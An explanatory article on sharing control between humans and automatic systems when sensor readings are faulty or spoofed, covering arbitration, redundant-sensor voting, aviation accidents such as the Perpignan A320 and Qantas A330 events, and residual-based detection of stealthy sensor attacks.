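# Sharing control between humans and autonomous systems when sensor readings are faulty or spoofed

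## Shared control and the ways sensor readings go wrong

In shared control, a human and an automatic controller both steer the same machine. Cars with lane keeping and automatic braking work this way, as do airliners and many drones. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, when robots in space could not yet work reliably on their own.

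Sharing control between people and machines makes sense because they tend to fail in different ways. A driver gets tired or looks at a phone. An automatic controller does neither, but it copes badly with situations its designers never considered. Both need to know where the vehicle is and what is around it, and much of that information comes from sensors that can be wrong. A false reading can mislead the machine, the human, or both. It can also lead to conflicting commands, with one braking while the other accelerates, and the system then needs a way to decide which command reaches the wheels.

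### The control loop

Åström and Murray (2006), in a textbook on feedback, describe the core of the automatic half of shared control as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Cruise control, which Chrysler offered in 1958, does roughly the same for speed.

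A vehicle that steers itself needs a few more parts. Its sensors turn physical quantities (a distance, a rate of turn) into electrical measurements. From these a program called the estimator works out the state, meaning the quantities a controller needs to know about the vehicle and its surroundings, such as position and speed. The estimator is there because no single sensor measures the whole state and every one of them is a little bit off. The controller compares the estimated state with the goal and computes a command. Actuators, such as the brakes or the motor on the steering column, carry the command out. The vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop starts over. It can run very fast: in PX4, an autopilot program for drones, the innermost controllers run about 400 times a second, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle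 sensors. (The title is a label that security researchers give to surveys that put a field in order.)

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how such systems withstand trouble, writes the loop as three equations, with *k* counting the time steps:

x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) )

y(k) = h( x(k), v(k) )

u(k) = π( x̂(k), r(k) )

The first line describes the physics of the system, whose next state x depends on its present state, the command u, and disturbances w such as a gust of wind. The second line gives the sensor reading y, which depends on the true state and on measurement noise v. The third line is the controller π, which computes the command from the goal r and x̂, the estimate of the state. The true state x does not appear in the third line because the controller has no access to it. If the estimate is wrong, the controller can compute a command that is right for the estimated state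 but not for the true one.

Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose gyroscope, which measures rotation, produced slightly false readings because of an attack with sound. The small errors passed through the estimator into the controller that keeps the drone level, and the drone became unstable. Many errors disappear before they reach the controller. Zhang and colleagues argue that a false reading does harm only if it survives all the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves, and they complain that earlier surveys rarely check whether this happens.

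### The second controller

The human also closes a control loop, with eyes as sensors and hands and feet as actuators. This loop is much more independent of the machine's sensors in some settings than in others. A driver sees the road directly, but a pilot in cloud reads instruments and a drone operator watches a screen, so whatever misleads the machine may well mislead the pilot or operator too.

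In shared control, the human and the machine each produce a command, but the vehicle can carry out only one. Authority is the power to determine that command. Arbitration is the rule or procedure that turns the two commands into one. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as determining "who controls what and when".

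Arbitration comes in three basic forms. Under fixed priority, the same party always prevails in a given condition. In automatic emergency braking, for example, the system overrides the driver and brakes when it detects an object in front of the car. Switching passes the whole task from one party to the other when a trigger occurs. A switch from machine to human is called a takeover. Blending continuously combines the two parties' commands, usually as a weighted average. If the driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 4 degrees left, equal weights produce 7 degrees left.

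Decades ago, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank made a related distinction between trading control, where the human and computer are active at different times, and sharing it, where both are active at once. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) use "shared control" only when both are active at once, which excludes a car that simply hands the wheel back. They also acknowledge that usage varies between fields. A broader definition that includes trading control is more useful for discussing sensor problems, since handing the wheel back is a common response to them.

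The three forms are mathematically related. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, with all the weight on one party. Of the 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 blended inputs and 12 traded control. Most of the 195 dealt with assistive, medical or manipulating robots and contain little about cars.

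Any rule for sharing control needs a condition that determines who prevails or how the inputs are weighted, and that condition often depends on the same sensor data. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) describes how this affects threshold rules, such as "swerve when the obstacle is nearer than so many metres". Noise, delays, missing data and false short-range readings can trigger the manoeuvre too early or too late, or make the vehicle switch back and forth between two behaviours. Both controllers in that paper are automatic, but a threshold between a human and a machine has the same weakness. Adding more safety mechanisms does not automatically help. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on the system's perception and found that timely intervention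 by drivers and automatic mechanisms was important for preventing accidents, but that these interventions could conflict and needed a way to resolve the conflict.

### A running example

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 metres behind another car doing 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The time to collision, meaning the time until impact if the vehicles keep moving as predicted, is therefore 30 ÷ 10 = 3 seconds.

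A car that is 30 metres behind another and travelling 10 m/s faster will hit it in three seconds if neither changes speed. *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) allows 2.6 seconds for a driver to react in an urgent situation, by which time the gap is only 4 metres. To avoid a collision, the driver would then have to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can manage even on a dry road. An automatic brake that acts at once needs only about 1.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly mind. The automatic system has this advantage only if its sensor data are correct.

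Now suppose the car measures the gap with its own radar but learns the other car's speed by radio, from a message the other car broadcasts ten times a second. The message gives 25 m/s instead of 15. The car then computes a closing speed of zero and an infinite time to collision, so the data look like ordinary traffic.

A much smaller error would be enough. Chen and Shin count a situation as risky when the time to collision is at or below a threshold, the larger of two values. The first is 4.5 seconds, which allows for an unhurried reaction and smooth braking. The second is the urgent reaction time of 2.6 seconds plus the time the car needs to lose its excess speed. With braking at 8 m/s², the second value is 3.85 seconds in this example, so the threshold is 4.5 seconds.

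| Reported speed of the car ahead | Computed closing speed | Computed time to collision | At or below 4.5 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 2.0 s | yes |
| 15 m/s (the truth) | 10 m/s | 3.0 s | yes |
| 15.5 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 3.2 s | yes |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 6.0 s | no |
| 25 m/s | 0 | none | no |

An overstatement of about 3.4 m/s is enough to remove the warning. An understatement of the same size only makes the car brake harder or sooner than it needs to, which can be dangerous on a busy road but is usually the less serious error.

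### Noise, faults, weather and attacks

Noise is the small random error that every working sensor adds to the true value. A reading of 15.5 m/s could easily be noise, and it leaves the warning in place. Without a limit, any error could count as noise, so Chen and Shin set an error bound in advance and treat a measurement as anomalous when its error exceeds that bound.

A report of 25 m/s is far outside any sensible bound, and it could have come about in at least four ways.

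The wrong speed reading could come from a fault, an unintended defect that makes a sensor report wrong values or none. For example, the speed sensor in the car ahead may have stuck at 25 just before that car slowed down. The cause could also be degradation, a loss of sensing quality due to surrounding conditions such as fog, glare, ice or dust. On an icy road, the driven wheels can spin faster than the car is moving, so a speed computed from wheel rotation comes out too high even though nothing is broken. Or the cause could be spoofing, which is deliberately making a sensor or receiver report false values. In that case, somebody has sent a message with the wrong speed.

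Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. It cannot itself produce a reading of 25, but it leaves a gap in the data that software has to fill, and one common choice is the last good value. Chen and Shin's system does this when too few correct readings remain to reconstruct the missing one. If the last message to get through was sent before the car ahead slowed down, the value in memory stays at 25.

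*SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes jamming from spoofing by what the victim loses. Jamming removes availability, because no measurement arrives, while spoofing removes integrity, because the measurement that arrives looks legitimate but is wrong. Airliners encounter both in their satellite navigation. Spoofing is generally worse, since any program can check for a missing value, but a carelessly handled loss of signal can be just as misleading, as the stale 25 shows.

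Engineers often use "fault" more broadly than this. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call the cause of any error a fault, even if it is malicious, and Bulusu does much the same. The narrow sense is useful because it separates accident from malice, but their distinction between faults, errors and failures is also worth keeping. An error is the part of the system's state that is wrong, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that may result. A stuck speed sensor is a fault, a computed closing speed of zero is an error, and the collision is a failure. If the car ahead had turned off the road in time, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure, and the fault might well have gone unnoticed.

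### Why the cause matters

Even if a fault or spoofing would produce the same number, the cause matters while the vehicle is on the road because each cause implies something different about the other sensors and about the next reading.

Sensor faults are roughly random. When one sensor breaks, the one beside it most likely still works, and faults don't tend to occur at the worst moment or skew the reading in the worst direction. This makes it useful to check one sensor against another, but faults can still be dangerous. A faulty sensor played a part in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

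Bad weather can make a vehicle's sensors unreliable as checks on one another. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists harsh weather as a common threat to these sensors, and fog that obscures one camera's view will also obscure the view of the camera next to it. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong at once. Avizienis and colleagues give a burst of electromagnetic radiation as an example from computing. A car with five sensors that are all impaired by fog therefore has less redundancy on a foggy day than five independent sensors would provide.

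In the running example, a random error of 5 m/s might go either way, and if it lowers the reading, the car only brakes too hard. An attacker picks the direction that hides the danger and waits until the gap is short. The attacker can also make the false values imitate ordinary noise, as Bulusu points out, and a check that looks only for statistically odd readings is then of little use.

Zhang and colleagues examine attacks that put a fake car into the data of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Against modern sensors, attackers still have difficulty placing the fake car within 5 metres of the victim, where it would directly trigger hard braking. But a fake car further away can have the same effect, because the software that predicts where other cars are heading may extend the fake car's path into the victim's. A defence that tests only for objects appearing suddenly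 at close range would miss this attack.

### Three questions

When a reading looks suspicious, it is easy to confuse the questions of whether something is wrong, which reading is wrong, and what the vehicle should do now.

In the running example, the first question can be answered fairly soon. If both cars were really doing 25 m/s, the gap would stay at 30 metres, but the radar gives 29 metres after a tenth of a second and 28 after two tenths. A one-metre difference might be noise, and it takes half a second for the difference to reach five metres, which probably is not.

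The readings are inconsistent, but there are several possible explanations. The radio message may be false, and the car ahead may be doing 15. The message may be right and the radar wrong, in which case the gap is not closing at all. Or the message and the radar may both be right and the car's own speed sensor wrong, so that it is really doing 35. Each explanation accounts for all the readings. Chen and Shin build their design around this ambiguity. They argue that earlier methods often assumed that only one true state could fit the readings, whereas on the road several combinations of faults and attacks can produce the same observations. It is also possible that no sensor is wrong. Bulusu describes drones that carry a new load while the software still uses settings for the old one, and such a drone can behave strangely even when every reading is correct.

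The third question is also separate, but Chen and Shin criticise their field for separating it too sharply. Detectors of bad data typically give a yes or a no, while methods for assessing collision risk assume that their input is accurate to within some bound, so neither is much help to the other. Their system has three steps, one for each question. It checks the data for contradictions, reconstructs the situations that could explain them, and assesses each available command against each of those situations. The last step is necessary even when the data are perfect, because a driver with flawless sensors can still accelerate into the car ahead.

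The third question can also sometimes be answered before the second. If either the radio message or the car's own speed sensor is wrong, a collision is three seconds away. If the radar is wrong, there is no danger. Gentle braking prevents a crash in the first two cases and loses a little time in the third, so the car can begin to brake before anyone has worked out which reading is wrong. This works because gentle braking does little harm. If a lorry were close behind, or if the vehicle were an aircraft that is in trouble when its nose goes too high or too low, the right command would depend on which reading is false.

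## Redundant sensors and majority voting

The simplest protection against a wrong reading is a second sensor that measures the same quantity. Suppose the car in the running example had two independent measurements of the speed of the car ahead, 15 and 25 m/s. At least one must be wrong, but the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which. If a third measurement is 15.2 m/s and only one of the three is wrong, it must be the 25 m/s reading, because 15 and 15.2 differ by no more than ordinary noise.

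The same reasoning gives the number of sensors needed to outvote any number of wrong ones. If f readings are wrong, in the worst case they all agree with each other, so it takes at least f + 1 correct readings to outnumber them. That makes 2f + 1 sensors in total, or three for one wrong reading and five for two. This count applies to sensors that all measure the same thing at the same moment, so moving vehicles whose sensors measure different quantities need a different count.

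Real readings almost never match exactly, so programs usually take the median, the middle reading in sorted order, rather than count votes. With 2f + 1 readings, f lie below the median and f above it. If at most f readings are wrong, at least f + 1 are correct, too many to all fit below the median or all fit above it. So the median is either a correct reading or a value between two correct ones.

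If the system averages the readings, one faulty value can distort the result. The average of 15, 15.2 and 25 m/s is 18.4 m/s, which gives a closing speed of 6.6 m/s and a time to collision of just over 4.5 seconds, long enough to remove the warning. With the median, 15.2 m/s, the time to collision is 3.1 seconds and the warning stays. The Airbus A330 takes the median of three values for most of its flight data, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

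### Voting with intervals

A sensor's reading is better treated as a range than a single number. The gap to the car ahead, for example, might be 30 metres, give or take two. Keith Marzullo worked out how to vote with ranges in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990). A sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds all the points that lie in at least that many intervals and returns the smallest interval that covers them.

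Suppose five sensors measure a 30-metre gap, and the designers allow for one wrong sensor. Sensor A reports 27–31 metres, B 28–32, C 29–33 and D 29–34. Sensor E is wrong and reports 31–37.

| Stretch | Intervals that cover it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 m | A | 1 |
| 28–29 m | A, B | 2 |
| 29–31 m | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 31–32 m | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| 32–33 m | C, D, E | 3 |
| 33–34 m | D, E | 2 |
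| 34–37 m | E | 1 |

The method requires at least four intervals to overlap, so it returns 29–32 metres. The four correct sensors alone would have given 29–31. Sensor E has widened the result by a metre, but the result still contains the true value. E can't be identified as the faulty sensor because all five intervals include 31 metres, but the method works without identifying it. A small error can do more harm than a large one. If E had reported 50–56 metres, the error would have been obvious and would not have affected the result.

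The result is also never wider than the widest interval from a correct sensor. Each end of the result lies in at least four of the five intervals, so at least three intervals contain both ends. Those three also contain everything in between, including the true value, so they are correct. This guarantee does not hold for two sensors when one may be wrong, because the method can only return a range that spans both intervals.

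The result depends on f, the number of wrong sensors the designers allow for. Suppose D also goes wrong and reports 31–35 metres, but f is still one. Four intervals now overlap only at 31–32 metres, which looks more precise than the earlier answer but excludes the true value. With f set to two, the method would have required only three overlapping intervals and returned 29–33 metres, a wider range that contains the true value.

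### When the voters receive different readings

Aircraft often have several computers, so that one broken computer cannot disable the system, and each may take its own vote on the sensor readings. A faulty sensor can send different values to different computers, for instance because its signal sits on the border between a 0 and a 1. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine problem, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, which describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

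Suppose three units, A, B and C, exchange measurements. A receives 15 from C, but B reports that it received 25 from C. A cannot tell whether C is faulty and sent two different values, or B is faulty and garbled what C sent. Adding a fourth unit, D, provides a third report of what C sent. If B is faulty, the matching reports from A and D form a majority. If C is faulty, the other three units at least reach the same conclusion, because they all compare the same three reports.

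Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that a group of units needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree despite f faulty ones. Fewer are enough if every message carries a signature that no other unit can forge, because a faulty unit then can't misreport what another sent. If a single voter receives every sensor's reading, 2f + 1 sensors are enough.

### What voting takes for granted

The case for majority voting rests on four premises: sensors fail independently, most of them are right at any given moment, the voter can detect a fault from the sensors' values, and a sensor stays rejected once the system has rejected it.

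The reliability of majority voting depends mostly on sensors failing independently. In a hypothetical system where each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, independent failures would disable at least two sensors on about three flights in a million. A single cause that disables two sensors at once on one flight in 10,000 would be more than thirty times as frequent as all those coincidences, and better individual sensors would hardly change the total. In general, once sensors are reasonably good, failures with a shared cause (common-mode failures) account for most of the remaining risk.

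### Two frozen vanes

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. It was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A320's computers normally stop the pilots from exceeding a limit.

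In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, trace the sensor failure to a rinse with cold water three days earlier. Workers had washed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. A little water got inside two of them and froze during the cruise, leaving both stuck at identical values. Placing these two sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage did not protect them, because the workers had rinsed both sides.

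The computers reject an angle that differs strongly from the other two, so they rejected the only correct one. Taking the median would also have given a wrong angle, because two of the three values were the same wrong number. The vote worked as designed, but it assumes that sensors fail independently and that most readings are correct, and neither was true here.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors. At about 4,000 feet they improvised a test of the protection that the frozen sensors had disabled, letting the speed fall and waiting for the computers to intervene. The stall warning sounded close to the correct angle, which showed that the third sensor still worked. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the tailplane fully nose-up. The trim soon stopped working, and he lost control.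 The low altitude and the handling of the trim contributed to the crash, along with the vote.

The security firm Pen Test Partners describes a similar, later incident on an Airbus A321, in which two sensors stuck and the computers discarded the valid third. This time the false values triggered the stall protection when there was no danger, and the aircraft descended without a command from the pilots, who had to keep pulling on the sidestick. Because the computers had rejected the valid sensor, a fault message named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the third data unit if necessary. The crew tried this without effect.

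Airbus considered matching errors when it developed the A330. The ATSB reports that the company judged a simultaneous failure of two data units to be "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours. The Perpignan crash involved an A320, so it does not refute that figure for the A330. But a probability that small is credible only if the failures are independent, and a careless wash is enough to make them dependent.

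### Spikes that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. Only one of the three units that supply flight data was faulty. It had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid.

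The computers could have ignored the faulty unit completely by taking the median, but the designers avoided the median for angle of attack because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong in the same way, a common-mode failure, and outvote the correct one on the left. To prevent this, the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2 and used all three only to check for outliers, which gave up the median's protection against a single wild value.

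If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers ignored the current values and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with anything. The check handled a sensor that jumped and stayed wrong, drifted away, or produced a single spike. It failed if one spike ended within a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

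Airbus reconstructed the sequence in simulations. Sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. The median of the three readings would have been close to 2.3, since the other two units were working normally. The average indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tailplane, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain's sidestick had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

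An angle of 50.6 degrees in level cruise is an obvious fault, but it appeared too briefly for one rule and at the wrong moment for another. The premise must therefore be stricter, requiring that a fault show whenever the check runs and for as long as the check needs. Airbus told the investigators it had assumed that the method could withstand any problem in a single unit. The ATSB found that a redesign of the method had introduced the flaw, and that a systematic examination of the transitions between the method's modes could probably have exposed it.

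The method filtered out almost all of the spikes on that flight. The same unit had produced spikes in 2006, apparently for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. The 2008 accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate within the limit that certification allowed for an event of that severity.

The spikes also caused a mild version of the Byzantine problem. Each flight computer has two channels that read the sensors at slightly different times, calculate the same commands, and compare results. Near a spike, the channels used different angles, calculated different elevator commands, and registered a fault in a healthy computer. After the second, smaller pitch-down, enough computers had stopped performing their roles that the aircraft reverted to simpler control rules. The pilots lost automatic trim, but the change also switched off one of the two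 functions that had pushed the nose down.

### A failed sensor that came back

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its display showed simultaneous warnings that it was close to flying too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth safely.

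The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a unit with six accelerometers. Number 5 had failed in June 2001 and kept producing high false values, so the unit had excluded it. The maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record at startup. Each time the power went off and on again, the part of the software that served the flight controls lost the exclusion. This did no harm until number 6 failed in 2005, when the software correctly dropped number 6 but then brought number 5 back into the calculation.

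So readings from a sensor that the system had correctly identified as broken in 2001 were steering the aircraft four years later. The error lay in how the software stored the result of the vote. Testing had missed it because nobody had tried the full sequence of a failure with high output, a restart, and a second failure. On four earlier occasions, two accelerometers had failed in other units of the same type without producing false output. Most broken accelerometers output zero, and using one of those again would have been far less dangerous.

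The unit's redundancy also helps explain why number 5 was still there. Because the unit could work with a failed part, the rules let airlines postpone the repair, and Boeing described removing a unit at that stage as an economic decision. Boeing had also given 777 crews no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the redundant design was supposed to prevent it. Boeing added one in 2006.

A second layer of voting made the upset less severe. The main flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the difference by choosing a middle value. Boeing had kept this step even though analysis during development had indicated that such false outputs could not occur. After the incident, Boeing recommended that airlines stop flying the 777 with the backup unit out of order.

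### Corruption after the sensors

Voting among sensors does not protect data from corruption after the vote. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 lost altitude in flight and diverted to Tampa, with 15 reported injuries. The autopilot stayed on throughout. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event found that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem was in one model of the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, so it could arise even if every sensor reading was correct.

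According to the law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), the aircraft lost only a limited amount of height, but in the worst case the fault could move the elevator far enough to overload the structure. About 6,000 aircraft needed new software or hardware, as ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports, and European regulators grounded any that had not been fixed by 30 November. Most needed only a quick software update, according to Kammel and Philip's *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (2025).

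Engineers had known about this kind of risk for years. In the Qantas case, the ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the data unit. It could not establish this, but it described such strikes as an ongoing risk for airborne equipment. A fourth angle-of-attack sensor would not protect against them. Protection has to cover the memory and computers that handle the reading after it leaves the sensor.

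### Sensors of different kinds

Copies of a sensor share its weaknesses, which is a reason to mix sensors that work on different physical principles. The backup unit on the 777 used fibre-optic gyroscopes, while the main unit used ring lasers. In cars, the choice is mainly between cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records detail and colour, but software has to work out distances from the picture. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly and copes well with fog, but it locates objects less precisely. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely and works in the dark, but fog scatters its light, as it does the light reaching a camera. Different types of sensor can therefore still share some weaknesses, and fog remains a common-mode failure for a car with cameras and lidar.

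Tesla, the best-known dissenter, began in 2021 to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the car has to choose between them, and that this ambiguity makes driving less safe. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, presented recordings in which radar lost track of a car that was braking hard, and others in which a bridge overhead made the Tesla slow down unnecessarily. Extra sensors also need calibration. Bulusu points out that when calibration drifts, a system that combines several kinds of sensor can misread the scene even though each sensor works properly.

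Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a camera system is wrong in 1% of situations, and radar and lidar are each wrong in 10%. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is wrong in about 1.2% of situations, so the car would do slightly better with the cameras alone. Now suppose that in fog the camera system is wrong 30% of the time while the others stay at 10%. The vote is then wrong about 6% of the time, and the cameras alone are five times worse. (The numbers are made up, and in real fog the lidar would get worse too.)

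Tesla's argument is therefore a good one against giving a poor sensor an equal vote, but a weaker one against having a second kind of sensor at all, because a system can weight each sensor according to the conditions. Musk's question about which sensor to believe is an old problem for systems with only two readings, which can show a disagreement but not which reading is wrong. Removing one sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the error. If glare hides a stopped lorry from every camera, a radar return at least conflicts with the camera images, and the car can respond, perhaps by braking gently. A car with only cameras has to detect from the images themselves that they are unreliable, and US regulators have investigated how well Tesla's cars do this and warn the driver.

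## Checking readings against a prediction

Voting needs several measurements of the same quantity, and a vehicle often has only one. Software can still check a single sensor against the laws of motion. A car travelling at 25 m/s will be about 2.5 metres further along the road after a tenth of a second. If its position reading has jumped by 20 metres in that time, the reading is wrong.

The check starts from the last known state and the command, and computes what the sensor should report next. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and this prediction. If the residual is too large, the program raises an alarm. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, a paper on protecting drones and cars from false readings, give a simple version of the prediction for steps of a tenth of a second. With the residual added, it reads:

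p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 a(k)

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Here p is the position, v the speed and a the acceleration. y is the reading, ŷ the predicted reading and r the residual.

In the running example, the radio message gives the speed of the car ahead as 25 m/s when it is really 15 m/s. With ten readings a second, the car ahead should travel 2.5 metres per step at the reported speed. The car behind also travels 2.5 metres, but its radar shows the gap shrinking by one metre, so the car ahead has travelled only 1.5 metres. The residual is therefore one metre at every step.

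If the random error in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, noise alone produces a residual of a metre or more about once in 22 steps, or every couple of seconds. One such residual is weak evidence that something is wrong, but five in a row are much stronger evidence, so a good test should consider successive residuals together.

### False alarms and delay

One of the most widely used tests is the chi-square test, according to Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, a study of how self-driving cars work out their position. For a single reading, the formula is:

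χ²(k) = r(k)² / S(k)

S is the variance the residual should have when nothing is wrong. It combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. The usual threshold is 3.841, which ordinary noise exceeds 5% of the time. For several readings at once, r becomes a list of residuals, S becomes a matrix, and the formula becomes rᵀS⁻¹r.

A residual of one metre gives 1² ÷ 0.5² = 4, just over the threshold. But if the test runs ten times a second and wrongly flags 5% of normal readings, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the threshold has to rise until only residuals above about 2.1 metres trigger an alarm. The false message produces a residual that large only when noise pushes it up, which takes seven seconds on average, and the collision is three seconds away.

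The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids much of this problem by adding up the residuals:

C(k+1) = max( 0, C(k) + |r(k)| − b )

The alarm sounds when the sum C exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b keeps C from growing when nothing is wrong. In the example, noise alone gives an average absolute residual of 0.4 metres, so with an allowance of 0.6 metres, C tends to fall back to zero. The false message adds about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 metres per step, so C reaches a threshold of 2 metres after about half a second.

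| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average delay with the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, alarm above 0.98 m | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Chi-square, alarm above 2.1 m | 1 hour | 7 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 2 m | 6 or 7 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 m | about 65 hours | 1 second |

Doubling the threshold of the cumulative sum doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 600 times rarer. These figures assume bell-shaped noise that is independent from one step to the next, and real noise is usually less regular. After half a second, the gap is 25 metres and the car can avoid a collision by braking at 2 m/s². Waiting the extra half-second raises that to 2.5 m/s², which is still gentle.

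The alarm shows that the readings conflict, but not which of them is false.

### A slow drift

Suppose both cars are actually travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres apart. The radar in the car behind has failed, so the car computes the gap from positions that the car ahead broadcasts. Those positions are false, and the error grows by 0.05 metres with every message.

The residual is 0.05 metres, far below the allowance of 0.6, so the cumulative sum stays near zero. The only alarms are the occasional false ones that noise would have caused anyway. After a minute, or 600 steps, the error is 30 metres. If the car behind has been holding the computed gap at 30 metres, the real gap is now zero.

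This result depends on each prediction starting from the last reading. That reading already contains all the earlier error, so the residual includes only the newest five centimetres. If the program instead started from one trusted position and relied on speeds from then on, the residual would grow from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15 metres, and the alarm would sound after about two seconds.

But errors in the speed would then add up as well. Worn tyres can cause an error of 2%, which at 25 m/s is 0.5 m/s, or 0.05 metres per step, the same size as the drift. A detector strict enough to catch the drift would also raise an alarm for cars with worn tyres.

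Most vehicles compromise. Their estimators use a Kalman filter, a method that starts with a prediction and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

x̂(k) = prediction + K r(k)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. With K = 1, the next prediction starts from the last reading, and with K = 0, the filter ignores the sensor. If a false position drifts by d metres per step, the residual settles at d ÷ K. For a drift of 0.05 metres per step, a gain of 0.2 gives a residual of 0.25 metres. This is still well below the allowance, so the estimate keeps following the false position. A much smaller gain would make the residual large enough to reveal the drift, but the vehicle would then depend on its own speed estimate for longer.

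Quinonez and colleagues explain that vehicles need sensors for control because engineers can't predict a vehicle's motion exactly. Every detector therefore has to tolerate some difference between the prediction and the reading, and an attacker can spoof readings that stay within that tolerance.

A stealthy attack uses false readings chosen so that the detector in use raises no alarm. The drift is stealthy against this detector, but a second, independent measurement of the gap would reveal it quickly, though some attacks are harder to detect.

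### Attacks that no detector can find

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an undetectable attack exactly. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t of a system that starts in state x and suffers an attack u. The attack is undetectable if, for the true starting state x₁, there is some other starting state x₂ such that

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

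In words, the readings under attack are the same as those that an untouched system would give if it had started somewhere else.

In the running example, such an attack falsifies both the message, so that it gives a speed of 25 m/s, and the radar reading, so that the gap stays at 30 metres. Two cars that really were travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres apart, would produce the same readings, so any test that raised an alarm during the attack would also raise a false alarm for those cars.

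Physics still makes the attacker's job much harder. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a detector static if it compares only readings from the same moment. A static detector would accept the lone false message, because a gap of 29 metres and a speed of 25 m/s are possible together. A dynamic detector, such as the residual tests above, also uses the equations of motion, so false readings have to agree with those equations at every instant. The lone false message fails this check within half a second.

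In some systems, an attacker who can also tamper with commands can change the system's state while the readings look normal. Certain combinations of false inputs set off an internal motion that cancels out in every reading. This hidden motion is called zero dynamics, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a dynamic detector misses an attack exactly when the attack excites only such motions. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, applies the theory of stealthy attacks to car steering.

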